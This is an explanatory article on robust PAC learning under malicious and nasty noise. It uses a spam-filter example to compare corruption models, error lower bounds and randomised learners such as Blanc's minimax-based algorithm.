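# Robust PAC Learning under Malicious and Nasty Noise

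## PAC learning and the two adversaries who corrupt the sample

Robust PAC learning is part of computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can infer from examples and how much data and computing time they need. The learner has to find a yes-or-no classification rule from labelled examples, some of which an adversary has already tampered with. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Under this standard, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, the learner's rule should, with high probability, classify nearly all new examples correctly. Valiant first assumed that every training example was genuine, but dropped that assumption a year later. Researchers have since defined a family of corruption models, which differ in what the adversary may change and what it knows when it makes the changes.

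Two of these models let the adversary forge whole examples. Under malicious noise, the training examples that the adversary can corrupt are selected at random, whereas under nasty noise the adversary reads the entire training set and then chooses which ones to corrupt. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to work out in general how this difference affects efficient learners. Both models are closely related to data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of the data used to train machine learning systems.

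### Learning a rule from clean examples

Suppose a company has collected 10,000 emails, each marked as spam or legitimate, and wants a filter for new mail. It turns every email into a list of yes/no features, each recording whether a particular word, such as "refund" or "meeting", occurs. The filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words that occur, and labels the email spam when the total passes a threshold. Geometrically, every email sits at a corner of a high-dimensional cube, and a flat boundary separates the corners labeled spam from the rest, which is why learning theorists call such a rule a halfspace, or linear threshold function. Researchers still study halfspaces over yes/no features. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) studies them on corrupted data.

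The concept class is the known set of candidate rules, which for this filter means every choice of weights and threshold. The target is the true rule, and the theory assumes that it lies in the concept class. This assumption may be false for spam, since it requires some weighting of words to separate spam from legitimate mail exactly. The input distribution, D, gives the probability of each possible email, and the learner usually does not know it. The error of a rule is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a fresh, uncorrupted email drawn from D.

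An algorithm (ε, δ)-learns a concept class C from n examples if, for every target c in C and every distribution D, it takes n pairs (x, c(x)), with each x drawn independently from D, and with probability at least 1 − δ outputs a rule h such that Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)] ≤ ε. The parameter δ allows for an unlucky sample. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrate the two parameters with a customs official who searches every traveller for a while to learn what smugglers look like. The official might settle for being right 80% of the time (ε = 0.2) and want to be 98% sure that one training period will achieve that accuracy (δ = 0.02).

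Success under every distribution sounds like a harsh demand. It is milder than it sounds because the training examples and the test examples come from the same distribution, as Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, point out. A kind of email too rare to appear in training is also too rare to add much error. (Kearns and Li draw positive and negative examples from two separate sources and require small error on each. For polynomial-time learning the two set-ups are equivalent, though exact error figures need not carry over from one to the other.)

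The number of examples this takes depends on how rich the class is. Angluin and Laird show that for a class of N rules, m = (1/ε) ln(N/δ) examples are enough if the learner outputs any rule that agrees with all of them. A rule with error above ε agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it agrees with all m with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm) = δ/N. There are fewer than N of these bad rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with all m examples is below δ.

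A conjunction, which older papers call a monomial, is a rule that labels an email "spam" when all of a chosen set of conditions hold, such as "refund" occurring and "meeting" not occurring. If the list has 100 words, a conjunction can require, forbid, or ignore each one, so there are 3^100 conjunctions. For 5% error and 99% confidence, the formula gives a sample size of about 2,300 emails, and the company has more than four times that many.

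Counting rules is a crude measure, and it fails for infinite classes. The usual replacement is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For halfspaces over d words, consider a blank email and the d emails that contain one listed word each. The threshold can give the blank email either label, and each weight can then give its own one-word email either label, whatever the others get. No larger set can be labeled in every possible way, so the VC dimension is d + 1. The necessary sample size grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. This remains true under corruption. The malicious-noise learner in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) needs a sample linear in the VC dimension.

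A single wrong label can break Angluin and Laird's procedure, because it can leave no rule in the class that agrees with every training example. The natural fix is to choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. ERM can take far too long on a large class. Theorists often avoid this difficulty by assuming the learner has an "ERM oracle", a subroutine that returns the best-fitting rule, but the resulting guarantee is only as practical as the subroutine. An efficient learner in the strict sense runs without an oracle, in time polynomial in the number of features and the accuracy parameters. Efficient learners for halfspaces exist on clean data. Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, names linear programming and the Perceptron, an algorithm from the 1950s.

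Whether a class can be learned efficiently can also depend on what the learner may output. A proper learner must return a member of the concept class, while an improper learner may return any rule that it can evaluate quickly. Pitt and Valiant's *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* shows that no efficient proper learner exists for rules of the form "one conjunction or another", unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly. Yet "(a and b) or (c and d)" is equivalent to "(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)", and rules of the second form are easy to learn from clean data. The learner keeps every two-feature clause that all the positive examples satisfy. The difficulty therefore comes from the required form of the output. A learner may also return a randomised hypothesis, which gives each email a probability of being spam instead of a fixed label.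 The error is then averaged over that randomness as well.

The definition above describes distribution-independent learning, in which the learner must succeed for every distribution D. In fixed-distribution learning, it only has to succeed on one known distribution. Common choices are the Gaussian and, for yes/no features, the uniform distribution on the cube. Under the uniform distribution, every word occurs in half of all emails, independently of the others. No real mailbox looks like that, so anyone who relies on a fixed-distribution guarantee has to ask whether the assumed distribution is close to that of their data.

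### Noise that touches only the labels

From here on, 5% of the 10,000 emails are corrupt, so the noise rate η is 0.05. The mildest model of this corruption is random classification noise, which Angluin and Laird introduced. Every email is a genuine draw from D, but each label flips independently with probability η < 1/2. Users who occasionally press the wrong button produce roughly this kind of noise. Angluin and Laird thought the model suited cases where a reliable process selects the examples and a separate, unreliable one classifies them. They warned against using it where a bad connection can garble the example itself.

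Random flips are benign because they change every rule's measured error in a predictable way. Suppose a rule disagrees with the target on a fraction d of emails, and each label is flipped with probability η. The rule is wrong and the label right with probability d(1 − η), and the rule is right and the label wrong with probability (1 − d)η, so the rule disagrees with the noisy label with total probability η + d(1 − 2η). At η = 0.05, the target disagrees with about 500 of the 10,000 labels, and a rule with 10% error disagrees with about 1,400. More data makes this gap easier to detect, so ERM can reach any accuracy as long as η is below one half.

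David Haussler, and then Michael Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie, developed the model of agnostic noise, or adversarial label noise, in the early 1990s. The adversary chooses a labelling function f, possibly a randomised one, that disagrees with the target on at most an η-fraction of the distribution, and the learner sees independent examples (x, f(x)). Suppose η is 5% and scam emails that promise a refund make up 3% of all mail. The adversary can label all of these emails legitimate and still change the labels on another 2% of the distribution. If some other halfspace fits the altered labels, no amount of extra data will expose the change. The model also gives a way to relax the assumption that the target lies in the class, by treating the best halfspace as the target and every email it gets wrong as a corrupted label.

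Blanc notes that, in guarantees for agnostic noise, some papers measure the learned rule's error against the target and others against the corrupted labels f. The two errors can differ by as much as η. On the spam data, an error of 7% under one convention could be anywhere from 2% to 12% under the other, so a reader comparing two papers should first check which convention each uses.

Shen lists Massart and Tsybakov noise as intermediate models between random and agnostic noise. Under Massart noise, the chance of a label flip may vary from input to input but stays bounded away from one half. Under Tsybakov noise, it may come arbitrarily close to one half for some inputs. In nasty classification noise, which is slightly stronger than agnostic noise, the adversary sees the drawn sample before choosing which labels to flip.

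### Malicious noise: chance picks the emails

Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, introduced the first model in which the adversary may forge the input as well as the label. In the form that Blanc and colleagues use, the sample arises one example at a time:

1. Nature draws an input x from D.
2. A coin comes up heads with probability η, independently of everything else.
3. On tails the learner receives the genuine pair (x, c(x)). On heads the adversary replaces it with any pair whatever.

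Kearns and Li assumed that this adversary knows the target, the distribution, the noise rate and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. It does not know the results of later draws or coin flips. Their practical examples of the source of errors were an "occasionally faulty teacher" and bad transmission equipment. They also argued that a theory that makes no assumptions about where examples come from has little reason to assume that errors are well behaved, since hardware faults can corrupt data in ways nobody foresees. Valiant had already suspected, in words Kearns and Li quote, that "the learning phenomenon is only feasible with very low error rates", and they proved that the noise rate sets a lower bound on the learner's error.

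On the spam data, the coin comes up heads about 500 times. The count follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of about 22, so it normally falls between 456 and 544. Chance alone determines which emails are lost. Of the roughly 300 refund scams in the clean sample, the adversary can overwrite about 15, and about 285 stay in the file with the right label.

The adversary can still do harm by filling the 500 places with forged refund emails marked legitimate. These would outnumber the 285 genuine ones, and ERM might well learn to let refund scams through. But the attack uses all 500 places and leaves traces in the file, which now holds near-identical emails with opposite labels and has "refund" in almost 800 emails where the company might expect 300.

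### Nasty noise: the attacker picks them

In *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999) let the adversary choose which examples to corrupt instead of leaving the choice to chance. Bshouty and colleagues (2002) published the full version in *Theoretical Computer Science*. The process starts with m clean examples, drawn independently from D and correctly labeled. The adversary, who knows the target, the distribution and the learning algorithm, looks at all m examples and replaces some of them with arbitrary ones. The only restriction is that the number of replacements must follow the binomial distribution with parameters m and η, as does the number of examples the adversary controls under malicious noise.

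Kearns and Li had already remarked that their results would also hold against a stronger adversary, who may alter a fixed fraction of the sample in any manner. They thought such an adversary realistic for "error bursts", when equipment fails repeatedly over a short time.

For the spam filter, the attacker now reads all 10,000 emails and chooses about 500 to replace. Replacing the 300 refund scams with the same texts marked legitimate leaves about 200 replacements for another campaign. No genuine refund scam remains to contradict the forgeries, and checks on word frequencies won't reveal the attack because the word "refund" occurs exactly as often as before. An attacker limited to malicious noise needs more than one forgery to outvote each surviving genuine email, whereas the nasty attacker removes a genuine email with one replacement.

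### Two powers, taken apart

Blanc and colleagues distinguish two powers that a nasty adversary has and a malicious one lacks. One is the power to remove clean examples. A malicious adversary in effect receives 9,500 clean emails, a fair sample of the company's mail, and adds 500. A nasty adversary starts with 10,000 clean emails, removes the 500 most inconvenient to it, and then adds 500, so the remaining clean emails are no longer a fair sample. Shen names this shift in the distribution of the remaining clean examples as one of the main technical obstacles to a proof.

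The nasty adversary also sees all 10,000 examples before it acts, whereas the malicious adversary acts in sequence and knows only the examples so far.

An adversary can have either power without the other. In strong malicious noise, a variant that Blanc and colleagues define, the adversary sees the entire clean sample and every place available for corruption, but coin flips still determine those places. In total-variation noise, the adversary must act before anyone draws a sample, but it can replace D and its correct labels with any distribution of labelled examples at total variation distance at most η. This amounts to taking up to 5% of the probability from anywhere it chooses and putting it somewhere else. The adversary has neither power in the contamination model that the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964, in which each example comes, with probability η, from a distribution of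 outliers that the adversary fixed in advance.

| Model | What changes | Who picks the affected emails | What the adversary has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | labels | chance | no adversary |
| Agnostic noise | labels | adversary | the distribution, not the sample |
| Nasty classification noise | labels | adversary | the whole sample |
| Huber contamination | whole emails | chance | the distribution, not the sample |
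| Malicious noise | whole emails | chance | the emails so far |
| Strong malicious noise | whole emails | chance | the whole sample |
| Total-variation noise | whole emails | adversary | the distribution, not the sample |
| Nasty noise | whole emails | adversary | the whole sample |

At equal noise rates, nasty noise is the hardest of these. A nasty adversary can imitate a malicious one by tossing the coins and corrupting only the examples they select, and can imitate an agnostic one by changing only the labels. Any learner that withstands nasty noise therefore withstands both. Random classification noise is the easiest of the eight, since a malicious adversary can reproduce it exactly by drawing an email from D and giving it the wrong label.

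Neither the malicious nor the agnostic adversary can do everything the other can. The malicious adversary can corrupt inputs as well as labels, but only the agnostic adversary can relabel every refund scam so that none keeps its true label. Blanc proves that this difference matters for learning, because no single learner achieves the best possible error against both malicious noise and nasty classification noise when learners may output randomised hypotheses.

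### Where definitions differ

Authors use "nasty noise" in slightly different senses. The original definition requires the number of corrupted examples to follow a binomial distribution. Blanc and colleagues note in a footnote that this constrains only the overall distribution of the count, so the adversary may save the larger budgets for the samples where corruption does the most damage. Many later papers fix the number instead. Chandrasekaran and colleagues have the adversary remove and replace exactly ⌊ηN⌋ of N examples, and call this "bounded contamination". *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (2026) allows up to ηn deletions and up to ηn additions, with the sample size held at n. In statistics, the fixed-count version is usually called "strong contamination".

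The choice between a fixed and a binomial count makes little difference to the company. With 10,000 emails at a 5% rate, the binomial count exceeds 500 by fewer than nine emails on average. Blanc and colleagues also prove that a learner that trains on a small random part of its data loses little when it moves from the fixed count to the binomial one.

Shen's algorithm for nasty noise works in phases and requests a new batch of data from the adversary in each, about log(1/ε) batches in all. The adversary corrupts each batch without having seen the later ones. This relaxes the original model, in which the learner gathers all its data at once, and Shen acknowledges that the result is not strictly comparable with earlier ones. If each batch contained only one email, nasty noise would become malicious noise. A company that holds a single file of 10,000 emails, all of which an attacker may have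 read, should look for a guarantee that covers a single batch.

Most of these models also assume that the data is mostly clean. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (2025) drops this assumption. Its adversary can only add examples, but it can add a great many, up to a limit Q on the ratio of all examples to clean ones. The spam file, with 9,500 clean emails among 10,000, would have a Q of about 1.05. At Q = 4, three in four emails could be forgeries. The paper's error benchmark grows in proportion to Q, so the weaker assumption results in a weaker error guarantee.

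The learner also doesn't need to know η exactly. Kearns and Li give it only an upper bound, reasoning that in practice nobody knows the true rate and that it probably changes over time.

### Choosing the model from the threat

The choice of model should depend on how data reaches the training file. Suppose the company runs a webmail service and trains on its users' reports. Spammers can add examples by opening accounts, sending themselves mail and marking it legitimate, but they cannot alter other users' reports. Malicious noise describes this well, with η set to a cautious upper bound on the share of reports from such accounts. If spammers might supply most of the reports, the heavy-contamination model is more appropriate.

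Now suppose an outside contractor labels the emails. The emails themselves are genuine, so a model that corrupts only the labels is enough. Random classification noise fits if tired staff make mistakes at random. But if they consistently misread one kind of message, or have been paid to mislabel it, the errors cluster, and agnostic noise or nasty classification noise is the safer model.

The nasty noise model is needed when someone, such as a dishonest employee or an intruder, can edit the stored file. It is also needed when an outsider without write access can get genuine emails dropped before training, for instance by filing false deletion requests or triggering a filter that discards suspected duplicates. Accidents can also require it. Suppose a faulty import job garbles one afternoon's mail, and that afternoon happened to contain most of a scam campaign. The affected emails were not selected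 independently of one another, so a guarantee for malicious noise, which assumes that independence, does not cover this case.

It is harder to know what an attacker has seen than whether the attacker can remove data, but it also matters less. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, show that hiding a dataset from the adversary adds little robustness beyond a polynomial reduction in the sample size needed. When in doubt, the company can assume that the attacker has read everything and spend its time working out whether the attacker can remove data.

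Blanc and Valiant also describe a threat by assigning a weight to each possible change to an example. An impossible change has infinite weight, and the average weight over the sample may not exceed 1. Nasty noise at 5% gives every change a weight of 20, so the adversary can change up to 500 of 10,000 emails. Agnostic noise keeps the weight of 20 for a changed label but gives any change to the text infinite weight. If a company's mail server signs incoming messages, so that nobody can alter their text unnoticed, but the labels sit in an ordinary spreadsheet, the agnostic weights apply to those messages.

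## The lowest error any learner can guarantee

Corruption limits a filter's accuracy even with unlimited training mail and computing time. Two different targets can produce the same corrupted file, so the learner cannot tell which target is the true one. Any rule it outputs will then be wrong about some mail under at least one of them. The amount of mail it gets wrong depends on the adversary and on whether the rule has to give every email a fixed label.

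### Two targets, one file

Kearns and Li turned this idea into a proof technique they call the method of induced distributions. It applies to any class with two rules that agree on two inputs, one positive and one negative, and disagree in opposite directions on two others. For the spam filter, two such rules might both label lottery scams spam and meeting invitations legitimate. The first would label refund emails spam and invoices legitimate, and the second would do the reverse.

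Suppose the first rule is the target. Of the two separate sources in Kearns and Li's set-up, the spam source produces a refund email with probability ε and a lottery scam otherwise, while the legitimate source produces an invoice with probability ε and a meeting invitation otherwise. Whenever the adversary gets a turn, it puts an invoice into the spam stream or a refund email into the legitimate stream. If the second rule is the target, refund emails and invoices trade places everywhere, including in the adversary's strategy. The learner then receives the following from the spam source:

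| Email | Probability if refund emails are spam | Probability if invoices are spam |
|---|---|---|
| Refund email | (1 − η)ε | η |
| Invoice | η | (1 − η)ε |
| Lottery scam | (1 − η)(1 − ε) | (1 − η)(1 − ε) |

The two columns are identical when (1 − η)ε = η, that is, when η = ε/(1 + ε). The same is true for the legitimate source. At that noise rate no amount of data can distinguish the two targets, and any fixed labelling of refund emails and invoices has error at least ε on one of the sources under one of the targets. A higher noise rate doesn't help the learner, since the adversary can leave some of its turns unused. To guarantee error below ε, a learner therefore needs η < ε/(1 + ε). For an error of 10%, the limit on the noise rate is about 9.1%.

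Solving the bound for the error gives η/(1 − η), which is 5.26% at a noise rate of 5%. An example with a single source of mail gives the same figure. If one refund template makes up 5.26% of genuine mail, two rules in the class might disagree only about that template. Of the 10,000 training emails, about 9,500 are genuine, and about 500 of those are copies of the template. The adversary controls the other 500 or so emails and makes them all copies of the template with the opposite label. The training set then has about 500 copies marked spam and 500 marked legitimate, and it would look the same if the opposite label were correct. Whichever label the learner chooses, it may be wrong about 5.26% of genuine mail.

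ERM matches this limit when it has enough data. The target disagrees only with forged examples, which make up a fraction η of the file, so the rule ERM picks disagrees with at most a fraction η of the file. In the worst case, all of its disagreements fall on genuine examples, and the rule is wrong on a fraction η/(1 − η) of them. The genuine examples are still a fair sample under malicious noise, so the rule's error on fresh mail will be close to its error on them.

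Kearns and Li's own guarantee is looser. Any rule that disagrees with at most a fraction ε/2 of the sample is good enough, provided η < ε/4, so at 5% corruption the guaranteed error is about 20%. Their proof requires (24/ε)(ln N + ln(2/δ)) examples from each source for a class of N rules. For conjunctions over 100 words, with 20% error and 99% confidence, that is about 13,800 examples from each source.

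The limit on noise is much stricter for a learner that trains only on positive examples, such as a filter trained only on confirmed spam. For conjunctions over n words, Kearns and Li prove that such a learner needs a noise rate below ε/(n − 1). With 100 words, 10% error and 99% confidence, that is 0.1%, or ten emails in 10,000. Their argument uses 100 candidate rules, each labeling an email spam if it contains one particular word, and 100 emails that each lack exactly one word. Each email is therefore spam under all the rules except one. To hide the correct rule, the adversary only has to add the one email that isn't spam to the spam stream as often as each of the other 99 occurs there. This takes little noise because each of those emails is rare.

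### Relabelling half the copies

A nasty adversary can overwrite genuine copies of the template as well as add false ones, so it can attack a template that is almost twice as common. Bshouty and colleagues use two targets that disagree on a single input with probability 2η. At a noise rate of 5%, the template makes up 10% of mail and appears about 1,000 times in the clean file. The adversary changes the label on 500 copies, so the learner again sees an even split, and any fixed label is wrong on 10% of mail under one of the targets. Under malicious noise, about 950 genuine copies would remain and outnumber the 500 forgeries.

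ERM again reaches the limit. In *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) count the mistakes it can make on the original clean sample. ERM's rule may disagree with as many as 500 emails in the corrupted file, and all 500 may be genuine. It may also misclassify all 500 emails that the adversary removed, since the learner never sees them. The total is at most 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 emails, a fraction of 2η.

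The adversary in this attack changes only labels, so the 2η limit for deterministic rules also holds under agnostic noise and nasty classification noise, as long as error is measured against the target rather than the corrupted labels.

### Letting the filter toss a coin

All of these lower bounds assume that the learner must give every copy of the disputed template the same label. A randomised hypothesis can instead label each copy spam with probability one half. Its error on the template is then half the template's share of mail under either target, which is 2.63% in the malicious example and 5% in the nasty one. Blanc points out that the deterministic bounds are asymmetric, since the adversary in effect produces random labels but the learner is not allowed to.

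Kearns and Li's limit of ε/(1 + ε) does not hold for randomised hypotheses, although they remarked that all their results do. Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues (1999), in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, replaced it with 2ε/(1 + 2ε) for learners that may randomise. At 10% error, this raises the highest tolerable noise rate from 9.1% to 16.7%. In terms of error, no learner can guarantee less than η/(2(1 − η)) under malicious noise. For the single template, this is because a filter that labels it spam with probability q has errors under the two targets proportional to 1 − q and q, so the larger is at least half the template's share.

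Matching that limit is harder, because a file can contain many disputed emails and a rich class of rules can connect them in complicated ways. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues came close to the limit with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs, which for 100 yes/no features means more than 2^100 emails. With a sample size proportional to the VC dimension, they could only reduce the error to 6/7 of the deterministic error, or 4.5% at a 5% noise rate, and their learner had to solve a combinatorial problem that seems intractable even with an ERM oracle. They asked whether a learner could achieve the full factor of one half with a reasonable sample, and Blanc answered yes in April 2026.

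### Choosing the odds

Blanc's learner chooses its odds with the help of a loss function. Write +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate, and let h(x) be the average label that the randomised hypothesis gives to email x, so that h(x) = 0.5 means "spam with probability 75%". For a candidate rule c, the loss is the average over the training file of

c(x)y · (2 − h(x)y) − h(x)y,

where y is the label in the file. If y contradicts c, this expression is −2 whatever h does. If y agrees with c, it equals four times the probability that h mislabels the email. A total loss of zero or less therefore means that h's expected number of mistakes on the emails that agree with c is at most half the number of emails that contradict c.

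If c is the target, at most about 500 emails contradict it, so h makes at most 250 expected mistakes on the 9,500 genuine emails, an error rate of at most 2.63%. In the disputed-template example, a fair coin makes the loss zero for both targets, and any other odds make it positive for one of them.

The learner doesn't know the target, so it needs one h whose loss is at most zero for every rule in the class. Blanc proves that such an h exists using John von Neumann's minimax theorem, applied to a game in which the learner picks a hypothesis h to minimize the loss and an opponent picks a rule c to maximize it. The loss is linear in h, so the loss of a mixture of hypotheses is the average of their losses. By the theorem, if the learner can keep its average loss at most zero against any probability distribution over rules that the opponent announces in advance, then some single mixture of hypotheses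 has loss at most zero for every rule.

A reply is easy to find. Let t be the average label that the announced distribution gives to an email. The average loss is at most zero whichever label the email has in the file, provided that the hypothesis answers with a value g(t) satisfying

2t/(1 + t) ≤ g(t) ≤ 2t/(1 − t).

If rules with 60% of the weight label an email spam, then t = 0.2 and g(t) must lie between 1/3 and 1/2. The filter should therefore label the email spam with a probability between 67% and 75%, which is higher than the 60% from copying the vote but lower than the 100% from always following the majority.

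Blanc's filter draws seven rules at random from the distribution and follows their majority, except that with probability 3/19 it follows a single rule. In the example, this gives a probability of 69%. Near an even split, the probability that the filter gives an answer must change exactly twice as fast as the share of rules giving that answer, and with a majority of five rules it changes too slowly. Majorities of seven rules form a class whose VC dimension is at most a constant multiple of the original class's, so the required sample size stays proportional to the original VC dimension.

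The minimax theorem shows that a good hypothesis exists but gives no way to find it. Blanc's algorithm does this with an ERM oracle:

1. Start with all the weight on any one rule in the class.
2. Form the hypothesis h from the current weights, using the seven-rule recipe.
3. Find the rule with the largest loss against h.
4. If that loss is at most ε, stop and output h. Otherwise move some weight to the rule and return to step 2.

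Step 3 is an ERM problem with weighted emails. An email has weight 1 if h always labels it correctly, 2 if h labels it by a fair coin toss, and 3 if h always labels it incorrectly. The ordinary oracle can solve this problem using a new sample drawn in proportion to the weights.

The number of rounds is of order 1/ε, and Blanc's formulas give at most about 12,800 at ε = 5%. Blanc first had a more ad hoc proof of the 1/ε bound, then simplified it after ChatGPT-5 suggested a connection to the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method of convex optimisation. Each round needs an exact or nearly exact answer from the oracle, but finding the best-fitting rule is intractable for many classes.

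### Why mixing rules from the class is not enough

ERM is a proper learner and achieves the best error possible for a deterministic rule. Blanc shows that picking a single rule from the class at random for each email can fail to achieve the best error possible for a randomised filter, even for a class of VC dimension 1.

Suppose there are 20 email templates and 20 rules, each of which labels a different template spam and the other 19 legitimate. The training file contains every template equally often, always marked legitimate. Under malicious noise at 5%, any of the 20 rules could be the target, because the true spam template may never occur in genuine mail, and the adversary may have used all the examples it controls to insert mislabeled copies of it.

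In any mixture of the 20 rules, some rule has weight at most 1/20. If this rule is the target, at least 19/20 of the weight belongs to rules that each wrongly label one of the other 19 templates spam, and each of those templates makes up 1/19 of genuine mail. The expected error is therefore at least (19/20) × (1/19) = 5%, almost double the limit of 2.63%. A majority vote of three different rules labels everything legitimate, which no single rule in the class can do, and it makes no mistakes here.

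A variant with agnostic noise uses all 20 templates equally often. Mixtures of rules then have an error of at least 9.5%, against a limit of 5%. This holds even if the learner knows the input distribution, so mixtures also fall short under nasty noise.

### What removed emails add

Blanc's malicious-noise learner also works unchanged against nasty noise. If the adversary removes 500 of the 10,000 emails in the clean sample, the learner makes at most 250 expected mistakes on the 9,500 that remain. It may also misclassify all 500 removed emails, which brings the total to at most 750 expected mistakes, an error rate of 3η/2. Before this work, the best deterministic error was 2η and the best lower bound for randomised hypotheses was η. Blanc proves that 3η/2 is the exact limit when the learner must succeed on every distribution.

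In the lower-bound argument, the adversary hides one kind of mail among many others. Suppose the clean file has 500 copies of template A, 500 copies of template B, and 9,000 emails that each occur once. The adversary replaces 499 copies of B with copies of A that carry the opposite label, and flips the label on the last copy of B. The learner sees about 1,000 copies of A, half of them marked spam, and about 9,000 emails that occur once. One of these is B, but the learner can't tell which. Its best strategy is to toss a coin for A and trust the labels of all the others. It then misclassifies half of A's mail and all of B's, for an error of 2.5% + 5% = 7.5%.

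This adversary doesn't need to see the sample. Blanc carries out the attack with total-variation noise, so the extra error comes entirely from the ability to remove examples. Blanc and colleagues' general method for converting malicious-noise learners into nasty-noise learners adds about η to the error, and the same bound shows that this cannot be improved in general.

### When the learner knows what mail should look like

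The attack on template B works because the learner doesn't know how common B should be. Suppose the company has genuine, unlabelled mail that the attacker could not alter, perhaps from a separate server log. The company can then see that B makes up 5% of real mail but is almost absent from the training file. It has no reason to trust the one surviving label and can toss a coin for B as well as for A. The expected error falls from 7.5% to 5%.

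Blanc proves that error η is possible in general under nasty noise when the learner knows the input distribution. The learner estimates, for every candidate rule c, how much corruption the adversary would have needed if c were the target. Emails whose labels contradict c are one sign of corruption. A second sign is needed, because an adversary who replaced B with correctly labelled copies of A would leave no contradictions. Blanc therefore adds a detector f, a function that flags certain kinds of email, and computes

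Pr[c(x) ≠ y or f(x) = 1 in the training file] − Pr[f(x) = 1 in genuine mail].

The largest value over a suitable set of detectors is a lower bound on the fraction corrupted, apart from sampling error. A second minimax argument then gives a randomised hypothesis whose disagreement with each rule c is at most this estimate for c, plus a small ε. The true target's estimate cannot be much above η, so the hypothesis has error at most about η. To know the distribution, the learner needs only a clean unlabelled sample, although it has to be larger than the labelled one.

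Blanc found no efficient way to run this learner, even with an ERM oracle, and left the problem open. Klivans and colleagues solved it in September 2026 using a method from online optimisation, which studies algorithms that make a series of choices and do almost as well on average as the best fixed choice in hindsight.

In each round, their algorithm uses a weighted mixture of rules to compute a majority-vote hypothesis and a detector for each candidate rule. With these fixed, the quantity to optimise is linear in the candidate's labels, so one weighted ERM call finds the rule towards which the mixture should move. The guarantee covers fixed choices of rule, including the unknown target, so the average of the hypotheses from all rounds has error at most η + ε against the target. The algorithm does not need to identify the target or take η as an input.

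The result settles the theoretical question, but the algorithm as written is far from practical because it makes (300/ε)^4 oracle calls, or about 1.3 × 10^15 at ε = 5%. Klivans and colleagues also achieve error η + ε without an oracle for some classes, including halfspaces on Gaussian data.

### When only the labels are corrupt

For agnostic noise and nasty classification noise, the lowest error a randomised learner can guarantee is also η. In these cases the learner doesn't need to know the distribution, because the adversary cannot change the inputs and so the emails in the file are already a fair sample.

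ERM doesn't guarantee the lowest possible error. Its rule may disagree with 5% of the labels and the target with a different 5%, so the two rules can differ on 10% of mail. Blanc's learner instead looks for a hypothesis that disagrees with each rule c no more often than the labels do, up to a small ε. The target is one of these rules and disagrees with 5% of the labels, so the hypothesis disagrees with the target on at most about 5% of mail.

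Researchers in algorithmic fairness already call this condition multiaccuracy. A predictor h is multiaccurate if the average of c(x)(y − h(x)) is at most slightly above zero for every c in a class. When the functions in the class pick out groups of people, this means that the average prediction for each sizeable group is close to that group's average label. Blanc proves that learning with optimal error under agnostic noise is equivalent to multiaccuracy, so existing methods for building fair predictors also give robust ones.

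The right odds for agnostic noise differ from those for malicious noise. Suppose a template appears 1,500 times in the file, 1,000 times marked spam and 500 times marked legitimate. If the file has 5% malicious noise and the template is actually spam, the optimal guarantee requires the filter to label it spam at least 75% of the time. If the file has 10% agnostic noise and the template is actually legitimate, the filter may label it spam at most two-thirds of the time. A learner that is not told which kind of noise is present cannot satisfy both requirements.

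### The limits at 5% corruption, and the data they need

The sample sizes in the table are for the randomised learners. They omit constant factors and the dependence on δ, and those marked with a tilde also omit logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension and ε is the extra error above the limit.

| Noise model | Best deterministic error | Best randomised error | Sample size | ERM calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
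| Malicious | η/(1 − η) = 5.26% | η/(2(1 − η)) = 2.63% | d/ε² | 1/ε |
| Nasty, unknown distribution | 2η = 10% | 3η/2 = 7.5% | d/ε² | 1/ε |
| Nasty, known distribution | 2η = 10% | η = 5% | d/ε², plus Õ(d/ε⁴) clean unlabelled | 1/ε⁴ |
| Agnostic or nasty classification | 2η = 10% | η = 5% | Õ(d/ε⁴) | 1/ε² |

For a halfspace over 100 words, d is 101. If the omitted constant were 1, a sample of 10,000 emails would give an ε of about 10% in the first two rows, which is larger than any of the differences between the columns. Blanc reduces the sample size to about d/ε for learners that can accept an error slightly above the limit, with 0.51 in place of 0.5 in the malicious bound or 1.51η in place of 1.5η in the nasty one. The same 10,000 emails would then give an ε of about 1%. A similar reduction is possible for agnostic noise at 1.01η. With a file of this size, the company should ask for a guarantee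 that accepts the slightly higher limit in return for a smaller ε.

Deterministic learners also need much more data as they approach their limit. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that any learner needs at least about ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, and that ERM needs about dε/Δ². Here ε is the total error, and Δ is the gap between the noise rate and its highest tolerable value, ε/(1 + ε). With d = 100 and 5% malicious noise, a 10% error would take roughly 2,500 examples by the first formula and 6,000 by the second. For a 6% error, just above the limit of 5.26%, the figures rise to about 17,000 and 140,000. These numbers again leave out constants and logarithms, but the comparison shows that ERM does not use the fewest examples to reach the lowest deterministic error.

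### Avoiding the coin toss

Some companies may want a filter that treats every copy of an email the same way, and Blanc shows that this is often possible. A hash function assigns each distinct email a pseudo-random number, which the filter uses instead of a fresh coin toss. Every copy of an email then gets the same label, while the mistakes on different emails still average out. With confidence 1 − δ, the extra error is of order √(p ln(1/δ)), where p is the probability of the most common email. If no email makes up more than a millionth of all mail, this is about 0.2% at 99% confidence, up to a constant factor.

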